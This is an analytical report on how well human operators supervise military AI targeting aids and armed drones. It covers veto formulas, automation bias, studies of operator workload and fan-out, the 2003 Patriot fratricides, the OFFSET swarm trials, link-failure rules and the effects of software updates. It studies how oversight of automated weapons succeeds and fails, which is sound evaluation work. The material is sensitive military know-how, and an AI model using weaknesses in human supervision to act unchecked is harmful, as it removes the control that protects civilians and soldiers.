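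Let $A$ be the cost of a wrongful attack and $R$ the cost of wrongful restraint, meaning a failure to attack a real launcher. The veto is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

$$A\,p\,c > R\,(1-p)f$$

With the numbers above, this holds if a wrongful attack is more than 3.3 times as bad as wrongful restraint. Many people would accept that ratio for a parked launcher that the drone could find again tomorrow, but they might not if the launcher were about to fire on a town. The veto also has to catch enough wrong attacks. If the operator caught only one in ten, the ratio would have to exceed about 20. Testers can measure $c$ and $f$, but commanders and lawyers have to decide the ratio.

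Overriding a machine can also cause a wrongful attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A drone operator who could only cancel attacks could not make that mistake.

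Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Inaction blocks an attack that needs approval but permits one on a countdown. The same reluctance to act would therefore probably raise $f$ when approval is required and lower $c$ under a countdown, so a licensing body shouldn't assume that values measured in one teaming mode hold in the other.

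### How often combinations beat the machine alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, which is close to the arrangement in the formula.

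Hedges' *g* allows comparison across different tasks by expressing a difference in average performance as a multiple of the spread in scores. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second difference depended heavily on which was better alone. The combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

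Two tasks from one of these experiments show how this can happen. The AI system was 73% accurate at both. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people using the system were 69% accurate. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and people using the system were 90% accurate. The formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the system's errors on the birds. On the hotel reviews, they overturned at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

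Their follow-up on generative AI reached a similar result with almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so they could have missed mistakes in the data, though the agreement with the earlier analysis is somewhat reassuring.

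Neither average predicts how a particular drone and operator will do, because results varied greatly between experiments, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers. If law or policy rules out using the machine alone, the relevant comparison is with a person working without the machine, and most combinations do well by that standard. But a licensing body choosing between an approval mode and a fully automatic one needs the comparison with the machine alone, and there people tended to add errors.

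### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias, or accepting the machine's output too readily, lowers $c$. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. An operator who stops looking at a stretch of road because the drone has marked nothing there risks an error of omission. A habit of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to fatal Patriot missile accidents in 2003.

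The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises $f$. It often begins when people see a machine make a mistake. According to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, they may then prefer human judgment even if the machine does better than people on average. Designers can provoke this reaction unintentionally. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that engineers tune automatic target recognition to avoid missing targets. This causes more false alarms, which can make operators trust and use the system less.

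Distrust can also raise $c$, since an operator who overturns many recommendations will overturn some wrong ones. So "trust the machine less" is poor advice by itself. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated operator would have a $c$ of 100% and an $f$ of zero.

An operator who trusts the machine the right amount on average can still add errors. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the operator, knowing this, overturns 5% of its recommendations at random. Then $c$ and $f$ are both 5%, and the team's error rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the machine's.

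Calibration therefore requires some way of telling good recommendations from bad ones. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope, with advice whose accuracy depended on the weather. The advice was right half the time overall, but it was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze, and always wrong in fog. A student who followed it in clear weather and ignored it in fog would have been well calibrated without understanding anything about the software. As the title indicates, useful communication helped people calibrate their trust, while giving the system superficial human features did not.

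### Target identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

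The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and the results fit that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not whether that reliance was sound. The participants also had little skill at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from a coin toss.

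In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. When the AI advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to civilians. This is promising for a licensing system, which depends on operators paying attention to test results.

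The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. Cadets were more accurate in practice, at 77% against the civilians' 52%, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also future officers earning a tiny amount of course credit, so their results may not apply to drone operators six months into a deployment.

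The study is less informative about $f$. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it, so the figure may not show severe algorithm aversion. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions out of nine).

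### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

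The first experiment tested 135 people in a laboratory and the second tested 423 online. In trials where the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, as people reversed their answers 65.1% of the time even with a plain machine that communicated through a text box.

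Using these numbers in the formula for a real drone would be a mistake. Participants could not look at the marked image again, so once they doubted their memory they had no way to check it. They never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They also had no relevant expertise, a limitation that Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when an operator has no independent way to check, which can happen in war.

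Serving personnel behaved quite differently in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In a separate essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information. He describes the research as a single study with clear limitations.

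This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a targeting system proposes. It does not settle whether they make good reviewers, because an operator who approves fewer AI-recommended strikes might be catching more of the wrong ones, cancelling more of the right ones, or both.

The contrast with Holbrook's participants could come from training, the stakes, or the tasks. A soldier looking at a strike proposal with an estimate of civilian deaths has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on remembering a symbol. Real stakes might make operators more careful than any experiment can, but the *Vincennes* crew faced real stakes and still shot down a civilian airliner. Military experience doesn't prevent lapses of attention either. In *Examining cognition in action*, active-duty US infantry soldiers in a simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot drill without any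 AI wrongly fired roughly 20–30% of the time. Reviewing a picture is a slower task than that drill, so those soldiers might do much better at it.

People's own accounts are weak evidence of how much they rely on a machine. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, found that no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But someone who reverses an answer because of a machine's advice may sincerely remember having their own reasons for the change.

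### Why rare errors are hard to catch

An operator who reviews 20 recommendations per shift will encounter about one error per shift if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one every 50 shifts if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At the lower rate, the operator gets almost no practice at spotting errors and has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be correct. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

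So $c$ can fall as the machine improves. Suppose an update reduces $p$ from 5% to 2%, and the operator, now seeing fewer mistakes, catches 30% of them instead of 60%. With $f$ still at 2%, the team's error rate falls from 3.9% to about 3.4%, so everyone may be pleased with the update. But the machine alone would now be wrong only 2% of the time, so the operator's check, which used to remove errors, now adds them.

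Deferring to a very accurate machine can also be reasonable rather than lazy. If an operator identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and a machine 99%, with independent errors, they will disagree about 590 times over 10,000 vehicles, and the machine will be right in 495 of those cases. An operator who knows this and always defers is acting sensibly given the averages, yet has a $c$ of zero. One who always follows their own judgment raises the team's error rate to 5%. The check becomes useful only if the operator has information about the particular case that the machine lacks, such as a report that a road crew with pipes is working nearby.

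### When operator and machine share the same misleading evidence

Decoys show why the source of the operator's information matters. If the enemy builds a convincing launcher out of plywood, the software may label it a launcher, and an operator looking at the same video will probably agree. Suppose 20 of the machine's 50 errors involve decoys that no operator can recognise from the video, and the operator catches 60% of the other 30. The operator then corrects 18 of the 50 errors, so $c$ is 36%, just below the break-even point of 38%. Tests without decoys would have put $c$ at 60%. The enemy has some control over which kinds of error occur, and would choose those that fool both the software and the operator.

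A second source of evidence might solve this problem, but more attentive operators would not. For example, a thermal camera could show that the "launcher" has no engine heat.

People can also pick up a machine's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants who had worked with a biased aid kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. An operator who learns to recognise launchers mostly from the drone's labels may therefore become less able to correct the drone's mistakes.

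### Remedies

Warning people that the machine can make mistakes does not seem to be enough to stop them deferring to it. Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the participant, but participants usually deferred to it anyway. They did so even though they had committed to an answer before seeing its advice, which is another plausible safeguard.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected results. In the 2026 one, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested two versions of an aid that recommended steering left or right. Participants followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time with the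 more transparent version and 51.3% with the less transparent one, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both versions, they followed 56.6% of the wrong advice and 75.3% of the right advice, which gives a $c$ of about 43% and an $f$ of about 25%. At those rates, human review would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than 36% of the time.

The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations can overcome distrust. But if a display that makes operators approve more strikes is equally persuasive when the machine is wrong, it will lower $c$ as well as $f$. The explanation "eight wheels and long tubes", for example, sounds convincing whether the vehicle is a launcher or a pipe lorry. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Showing the operator where the tubes are and offering a second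 picture from another angle would encourage this better than a sentence of justification.

Even poor aids sometimes help, perhaps because people can verify their output. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* had people search for a letter T among Ls, with boxes marking where a simulated AI system had supposedly found one. The boxes improved performance over unaided search even when only half of them were correct, since participants could look inside a box and check. Sonar images are harder to check. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve detection when operators were alert. Tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, which complicates any procedure that lets operators overrule the machine when they feel sure.

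Some researchers have tried forcing people to think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by making them wait for it or ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. The methods would need testing on operators who have only seconds to decide.

The effect of adding a second operator depends on whether either operator can reverse a recommendation alone or both must agree. Take the original machine, with $p$ = 5%, and two independent operators who each have $c$ = 60% and $f$ = 2%. If either can reverse a recommendation, the team's error rate is about 4.6%, higher than with one operator, but only 8 of the machine's 50 errors get through instead of 20. If both must agree, the rate falls to about 3.2%, but 32 of the machine's errors get through. Operators in a real crew are unlikely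 to be independent of each other. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews who received wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with each other before deciding.

A more promising approach is to have the operator review only some of the recommendations. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, although the 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, too few to show a significant benefit. Suppose the drone's software marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 40 of its 50 errors. An operator who reviews only those 100, with the same $c$ and $f$ as before, corrects 24 errors and changes about one right recommendation to a wrong one. The team then makes 27 errors,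 compared with 39 when the operator reviews everything. However, $f$ might be higher for hard cases, and at 20% most of the gain would disappear.

Under selective review, the reviewer also can't veto the other 900 recommendations. If all 1,000 recommendations were attacks, selective review would allow 26 wrongful attacks, compared with 20 under full review, but would cancel one justified attack instead of 19. Full review would still be better if a wrongful attack were more than about three times as bad as cancelling a justified attack on a launcher.

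## How many machines one person can supervise, and how fast

An operator who catches 60% of a drone's mistakes while watching only that drone will probably catch a smaller share of them while watching seven. People can switch quickly between tasks, but they solve difficult problems one at a time, so drones that need help at the same moment have to wait their turn. The operator's attention therefore limits how many machines one person can supervise, and a simple calculation gives a first estimate of that number.

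### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. For example, a reconnaissance drone might search a forest road for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator might need 20 seconds to check its video and give one. Each drone then takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time every 140 seconds, so the operator can serve seven drones.

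With $N$ for neglect time and $I$ for interaction time, the number of machines is

$$F = \frac{N+I}{I} = \frac{N}{I} + 1 = \frac{120}{20} + 1 = 7$$

The extra one is the drone the operator is handling while the other six fly unattended. Robotics researchers call the total the fan-out, and Olsen and Wood described how to measure it in *Fan-out*. The formula applies to machines of the same kind that work independently of one another.

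An operator with seven drones would be busy every second, so seven is the most one person could supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four drones are manageable, since they take up 80 of every 140 seconds (57%), but five are slightly too many (71%).

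Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting to the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these waits ($W$) add up to 20 seconds per interaction, the fan-out falls to

$$F = \frac{N}{I+W} + 1 = \frac{120}{20+20} + 1 = 4$$

Twelve people, most of them cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in a test of how long such waits last. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem and 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including the waits in the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected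 within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the wait times suggest that operators lose more time to problems they haven't noticed than to the queue.

Neglect time can mean either how long a robot can manage alone or how long its operator thinks it can, and Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Fan-Out Revisited*. If the operator in our example believed the drones could manage alone for 240 seconds, the formula would give a fan-out of 13, but each drone would perform badly for half of its unattended time. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out.

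### When several machines need help at once

The calculation for seven drones works only if their requests arrive evenly, one every 20 seconds. If they arrive at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the other six drones will need help during any 20-second interaction. With four drones in total, the chance is still about 39%.

Assuming random timing is also optimistic, because the causes of trouble in war often affect every drone at once. A gust of wind, a jammed satellite signal or a burst of gunfire could make all seven need help in the same second. The operator would reach the second drone after 20 seconds and the seventh after two minutes. If the drones were drifting towards a power line and would hit it in 15 seconds, the operator could save only the first. The average workload for the flight might still look comfortable, so a licensing body that saw only averages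 would miss the problem. Testers should include trials in which several drones fail at once, and record how long the last one waits.

### The time budget for a veto

An operator's power to stop an attack is useful only if they can use it in time. They have to notice that a decision is needed, understand the situation and decide. The order then has to reach the drone and take effect. The table shows invented times for the armed drone, which gives the operator a 20-second countdown before it attacks.

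| Step | Watching this drone | Busy with another drone | Watching, with a weak radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the countdown | 2 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| Understand the picture | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Transmit the order | 1 s | 1 s | 9 s |
| Order takes effect | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 14 s | 24 s | 22 s |

Only the operator in the first column can stop the attack. The other two have the same button and formal authority, but the drone attacks before their order takes effect. The busy operator also takes longer to understand the picture, because they have to recall what this drone was doing and where. Cummings and Mitchell expected such a delay but could not measure it separately.

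Even the first operator will sometimes be late. If the total time follows a bell curve with a mean of 14 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about 7% of cancellations will miss the deadline. A licence should therefore specify how often an order must arrive in time, not only the average response time.

Late orders also change the team's error rate. In the previous section's example, the machine made 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the operator corrected 30 of them and added 19, for a total of 39. If half of the operator's orders arrive too late, the operator corrects only 15 and adds about 10, for a total of about 45. If every order is late, the total is 50, so the supervised machine makes as many errors as it would alone.

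### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. Armed forces call this fratricide.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a strike mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming towards them, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their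 rules allowed.

The crew had a minute, four times as long as the attentive drone operator needed, but the information they needed was not on their screen. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. According to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the accident, though other systems might have prevented it.

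After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. In theory they could have vetoed the launch, but they didn't think to do so because no one intended to attack.

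Such mistakes were likely because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Brookings cites Defense Science Board figures showing that the first 30 days of the war included 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If a system mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would report about two false missiles for every nine real ones.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. In 2004 his laboratory investigated the shootdowns at the request of the Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of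 boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley mainly criticized the Army rather than the crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut crews' training and experience while telling them to trust the system without question. Crews trained largely through what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", which did not prepare them to doubt a classification. The board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. He concluded that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

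The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He does not oppose automatic fire in every case. He thinks operators who insisted on checking each shot would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

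### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme ran a series of field exercises in which swarms of small drones and ground robots entered mock towns to find and secure simulated targets. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size, although fan-out suggests that this is impossible.

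The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave most orders to groups. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, for instance, the software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The fan-out formula does not apply well to group orders because, according to *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), older fan-out models cover only one-to-one interaction, in which each machine needs its own share of attention.

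Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached that level. But the share was 16% in the first 35 minutes of a day when distinguished visitors were watching, as the commander tried to free blocked drones and launch more. The longest overload, on another day, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. In four minutes, twelve of the armed drone's 20-second countdowns could run out in a row.

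The measurements also have gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, even though vision was probably the most heavily loaded sense. The noise meter failed repeatedly. Stress seems to have inflated some estimates of physical effort, so the errors are not all in the same direction.

Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system, so the result may not apply to an ordinary soldier after a short course. Some of the robots were virtual, and other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on instructions. The targets carried printed tags that the robots' software could read easily, so the commander did not have to make the hardest judgment in the strike-support task, which is whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. One person can evidently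 move a hundred robots around a town, but this does not show that one person could approve a hundred attacks.

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the automatic selection of robots could not be trusted and every robot had to be picked by hand. Workload depends less on the size of the swarm than on how many separate decisions the operator must make. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system that its developers tested with one operator and more than 150 vehicles, but the vehicle count alone is not a measure of how many decisions that operator had to make.

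Adams told IEEE Spectrum that adding ground robots raised workload and often lowered performance in earlier research. She added that aerial drones meet fewer physical barriers, so they may need less help.

The US Air Force has planned for much smaller teams with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter. In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave two per fighter as a planning assumption, not a measured limit. If flying and fighting take 60% of the pilot's attention, a 140-second cycle leaves 56 seconds for the uncrewed jets, enough for two at 20 seconds each.

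### When the link fails

At 1:31 p.m. on 17 November 2021, the OFFSET team launched its swarm in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The commander's display was not receiving position data from the robots. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Team members urged the commander to recall the rest. The commander knew what was wrong and what to do about it, but could not send the order until the data returned. The recall began at 1:37.

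An armed drone needs a rule for whether to attack or hold fire when its link fails during a countdown. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommended attacks are wrong and the link fails during 200 of the countdowns. If the failures are random, those 200 attacks will include about 2 wrong ones. Holding fire prevents those 2 but also misses 198 real launchers. It is therefore better than attacking only if a wrongful attack is at least 99 times as bad as missing a launcher, compared with about 3.3 times for the operator's veto in the previous section. The veto's threshold is lower because the operator can tell some wrong attacks from right ones, whereas holding fire whenever the link fails stops both alike.

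That calculation overstates what is lost by holding fire if the drone can wait for the link to return and try again. It understates the loss if an enemy learns that the drone holds fire when the link is lost, since the enemy could then protect every launcher with a jammer. A compromise is to let the drone continue only within narrower limits, such as on a closed military road where the machine's error rate is known to be very low. Whichever rule the army chooses, testers should cut the link at different points in the countdown, including just after the operator presses the button.

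### Faster options from machines

The US Air Force has been studying how machines could speed up an earlier step, working out what to do. In 2025, its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) brought officers and software companies together in Las Vegas for three short trials. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, in April, when they built prototype tools for battle management (directing forces during combat).

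The performance figures come from the Air Force, which sponsored the experiments. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reported that in the second trial, held in the summer, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people did. It also claimed that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but this is a projection, not a test result. The title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that the tests also produced hallucinations, or confident but false output.

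The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third trial, in September, the tools produced complete courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were viable. But this compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover the kind of scenario used in the trial. Planners trained for such scenarios might have narrowed the gap.

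These figures measure the speed and quality of the options, not how well people chose among them. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, an officer would have 300 to review per problem. At ten seconds each, that would take 50 minutes, longer than people took to write their own plans. In practice, the officer would look at only the first few options on the list, so the software's ranking would largely determine the choice. Officers may still be good at spotting bad plans. The Air Force could test this by planting flawed plans among the good ones and counting how many of the flawed ones officers reject in the time available.

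### Giving the operator more time

The most direct way to shorten queues is to give each operator fewer machines. If seven drones need help at once, the last one waits 120 seconds, while with four drones it waits 60. But fewer machines will not necessarily make the operator more alert. The Patriot crews were not overwhelmed by a hundred simultaneous requests, and having less to do can make boredom worse.

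Adding a second operator also cuts the longest wait to 60 seconds while keeping all seven drones. On the last day of the OFFSET exercise, two commanders divided the town between them, and the one whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded. Radio failures left that commander idle for part of the session, which may also have contributed to this result. Near the end, both commanders were sending robots to the same side of town and had to coordinate aloud, because neither could see the other's orders until the system issued them.

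The longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from problems the operator had not noticed. Alerts can reduce these delays, but their content matters. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of what the drones needed at that moment. An alert that a particular drone has left its route is probably more useful than a forecast of a busy period ten minutes away.

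Limits that people set before launch need no attention during the flight and still work if the radio fails. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence its decisions. A rule against the armed drone attacking within 200 metres of a bus stop would protect passengers even if the operator were looking at another screen. But someone has to think of the danger beforehand. Limiting the drone's search area would not have helped with the lorry carrying pipes if it was driving down the permitted road.

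Slower defaults give the operator time to deal with unforeseen problems. Extending the countdown from 20 to 40 seconds would let all three operators in the time budget stop the attack. It would also let more launchers escape, as any delay before an attack does.

Requiring approval is the most cautious default, because a distracted operator then delays an attack instead of permitting it. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby was an attempt at such a default, but it failed because an order to get ready also released the weapon. Testers could look for this fault by giving crews routine orders during a trial, with the weapon in each of its modes, and checking whether any order makes it fire.

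## What happens to the licence when the machine or the operator changes

Every trial of a drone and its operator tests one version of the software with people who are used to it. When developers install a new version, the old results may overstate how well the team performs, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

### How a better machine can make a worse team

Suppose the armed drone's software classifies 100 vehicles as launchers or harmless traffic. It is wrong about all 20 that stand under trees and right about the 80 in the open. The operator has learned this pattern and checks the vehicles under trees. They correct all 20 mistakes and accept the other labels without looking, so the team makes no errors.

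The developers then retrain the software, and it gets 90 of the 100 right. It now recognises 18 of the 20 vehicles under trees but mislabels 8 in the open, perhaps because the new training pictures all came from overcast days. The operator still checks only the vehicles under trees.

| Old version | New version | Vehicles | Does the operator check? | Team errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
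| Right | Right | 72 | No | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | No | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Yes | 0 |

The machine's errors fall from 20 to 10, while the team's errors rise from 0 to 8. To detect this kind of problem, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, defined a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right:

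$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}} = \frac{72}{80} = 0.9$$

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, so developers who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

The example assumes that the operator knows exactly where the old version fails, corrects every mistake there, and does not notice that the software has changed. An operator who caught only 12 of the original 20 mistakes would have left 8 errors before the update and would leave about 9 after it, so the team would not benefit from the machine making half as many errors. An operator who has stopped looking at the vehicles under trees and reverses every label there would do much worse. That habit worked perfectly with the old version, but it would now make 18 correct labels wrong, for a total of 26 errors.

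The same update would help an operator who did not know where the machine tended to make mistakes. If that operator corrected 60% of wrong labels and overturned 2% of right ones, regardless of where the vehicles stood, the team's errors would fall from 9.6 to 5.8 per 100. The update does the most harm to the operators a licensing body would most want, those with calibrated reliance, who had learned when to follow the old machine and when to override it.

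### Evidence that updates disrupt teams

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers who sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective. An AI adviser recommended a label for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they requested the right answer instead. The correct labels were random, so workers could not learn the task itself, only where the adviser failed, for example on blue squares.

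Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, so that the adviser failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose adviser had stayed at 80%, though their performance later stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors.

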